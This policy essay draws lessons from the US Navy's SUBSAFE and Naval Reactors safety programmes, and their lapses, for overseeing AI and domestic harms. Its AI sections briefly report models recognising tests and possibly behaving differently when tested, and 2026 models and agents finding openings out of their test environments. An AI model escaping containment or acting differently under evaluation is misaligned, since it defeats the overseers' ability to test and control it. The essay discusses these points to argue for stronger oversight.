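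In January 2005, USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed near Guam. The impact killed one sailor and wrecked the forward ballast tanks, but the hull held and the crew surfaced and sailed home. SUBSAFE had helped the crew survive the mistake, but it had done nothing to improve the submarine's navigation, which was outside its scope.

### Complacency, forged tests and cheating

SUBSAFE deteriorated after a period of success. In 1985 the Navy set up an independent safety office, whose audits found discrepancies. A group of senior engineers then reviewed the programme and, according to Sullivan, found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", with people starting to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency. Auditors had previously looked only at individual ships,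 but afterwards they also audited shipyards and headquarters every two years.

That same year, 1985, metallurgist Elaine Thomas began falsifying tests at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that cast steel for submarine hulls, and she continued until 2017. Her false results covered at least 240 batches, about half of the foundry's steel for the Navy, according to The Day's *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs*. The castings went into parts for 30 submarines, and a judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The Department of Justice announced that her employer, Bradken, had earlier paid almost $10.9 million to settle the government's claims.

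This is the worst known failure of SUBSAFE's method. The programme relies on signed records, and Thomas supplied false ones. The Navy's oversight failed to expose her for 32 years, until a colleague training to replace her noticed suspicious results. Prosecutors didn't allege that any hull had failed, perhaps because designers leave a margin for weak steel. The Navy still spent $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the parts, Fox News reported.

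Naval Reactors had a similar problem with its training. In 2014 a sailor at the reactor school in Charleston, South Carolina, reported that someone had offered him the answers to an exam. Investigators found that sailors qualifying as instructors had been sharing answers for at least seven years, and the Navy expelled at least 34 of them. In 2007, sailors on the submarine USS Hampton skipped checks of the reactor's water chemistry and invented the results. In both cases the people closest to the reactor broke the rules despite the programme's strict culture, though that culture also produced the Charleston sailor who refused to join in.

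### Where the Navy stayed careless

If military discipline explained these programmes, the rest of the Navy should be equally safe. It isn't.

In 2012 a shipyard worker started a fire aboard the submarine USS Miami, and the Navy scrapped the submarine because repairs would have cost too much. SUBSAFE does not cover fire. In 2017 the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collided with merchant ships within ten weeks of each other, killing 17 sailors. Congress's auditors found that more than a third of the warfare certifications for the cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. Commanders had kept sending these crews out because they had too few ships. The Navy then created a separate group in Japan to check whether crews were ready.

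In November 2021, jet fuel from the Navy's Red Hill storage tanks in Hawaii leaked into a water system serving about 93,000 people, many of them military families. The Navy had known about earlier leaks. Hawaii's health department, a civilian regulator, ordered the Navy to stop using the tanks.

Being civilian doesn't guarantee safety either. NASA is a civilian agency whose accidents are highly visible and endanger its own astronauts, yet it lost two space shuttles and 14 people. Its interim report on the Navy's submarine programme highlighted the Navy's rare use of waivers and its separate office for checking compliance (NASA, 2002). Six weeks after NASA finished that report, Columbia broke up in February 2003, and the accident investigators found that NASA's own safety staff lacked such independence. Admiral Bowman, then the director of Naval Reactors, told Congress that no agency could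 create a culture like his overnight or by directive (Bowman, 2003).

### Four conditions

The Navy's successes and failures suggest that four conditions matter more than whether an organisation is military.

| Danger | Does an accident stop the body's own work? | Do people understand the hazard? | Can an independent safety office stop the work? | Who gets hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding in submarines | Yes | Yes | Yes | The crew |
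| Destroyer collisions, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Not in practice | The crew |
| Red Hill fuel leak, 2021 | Barely | Yes | Only the state did | Mostly military families |
| Misaligned AI | Sometimes | Poorly | No | Mostly outsiders |
| Discrimination, consumer harm and loss of privacy | No | Fairly well | No | Residents outside the agency |

The destroyer collisions are the most useful comparison. They killed the Navy's own people, badly damaged expensive warships and had causes that sailors have understood for centuries. The Navy therefore had the motive and the knowledge to prevent them, but lacked someone who could keep an unready ship in port. Red Hill suggests that harm to the Navy's own community isn't enough to make it operate safely when its ships can still sail.

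Nuclear commanders thought safety locks reduced readiness, but a submarine that floods can't fight. Rickover's crews also lived next to the reactor and depended on it for air, water and heat. He said he wanted his work to be so safe that he would happily let his son operate it.

### Which conditions hold for misalignment?

An AI system that deceives its users would damage a security agency's work if the agency used it. Accordingly, in June 2026 the White House asked more of the armed forces' own AI than of commercial models. A large-scale loss of control over AI would hurt everyone, including security officials, but that danger is more remote to them than a reactor accident is to a submarine crew.

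The comparison with AI is weakest on understanding how failures happen. SUBSAFE's engineers never learned exactly why Thresher sank, but they knew how water gets into a hull and how a crew can bring a submarine to the surface. Nobody has a comparably complete list of the ways a model might go wrong. Developers also can't easily produce objective evidence that a model is honest, because a model, unlike a steel sample, might behave differently when tested. Some of the models that AISI studied could recognise tests when asked.

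Containment is a better match. A programme like SUBSAFE could cover everything that keeps a model inside its test environment and lets people shut it down, including network connections, passwords and the model's weights. Before each dangerous test, somebody would have to sign off on evidence that the environment had no route to the internet. An auditor who asked for that evidence might have found the openings that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used in 2026.

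Even then, containing an AI differs from keeping water out of a submarine, because an AI can search for leaks, as OpenAI's agents did. A containment programme for AI would therefore need to test its barriers against an opponent, which security agencies do well. Its narrow scope would also be a drawback, because a model that lied to customers without leaving its servers would pass every check.

AI oversight lacks the power to stop work, a gap that could close fastest because it is a matter of law. Neither AISI nor the officials who review models under the June order have this power. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic that month was an emergency measure, not a requirement that an independent office agree before anyone proceeds. If Congress created such an office, it would also need a term or budget that the White House couldn't easily cut, as Executive Order 12344 gives the reactor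 director.

### And for domestic harms?

Domestic harms meet fewer of the conditions, even though people understand some of them better. An auditor can measure whether hiring software rejects women more often than men, and could record the result much as SUBSAFE records a weld. But an intelligence agency can succeed at its job while software turns away qualified applicants across the country. The victims don't work at the agency, and nobody there has a reason to listen to a recording of what happened to them. When the agency's own surveillance does the harm, protecting people may make its work harder.

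Naval Reactors protects outsiders partly out of self-interest, because foreign governments could turn its ships away if they distrusted the reactors. Its official history says that the programme recognised from the beginning that environmental safety would be key to the acceptance of nuclear ships at home and abroad. The programme has published annual environmental reports since the 1960s, and its ships can now visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies.

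Few people affected by AI have that kind of leverage over a security agency. A company can refuse to submit its model, and an ally can refuse to share information. But a rejected job applicant has nothing the NSA needs, and someone whose messages it has searched probably doesn't know about the search.
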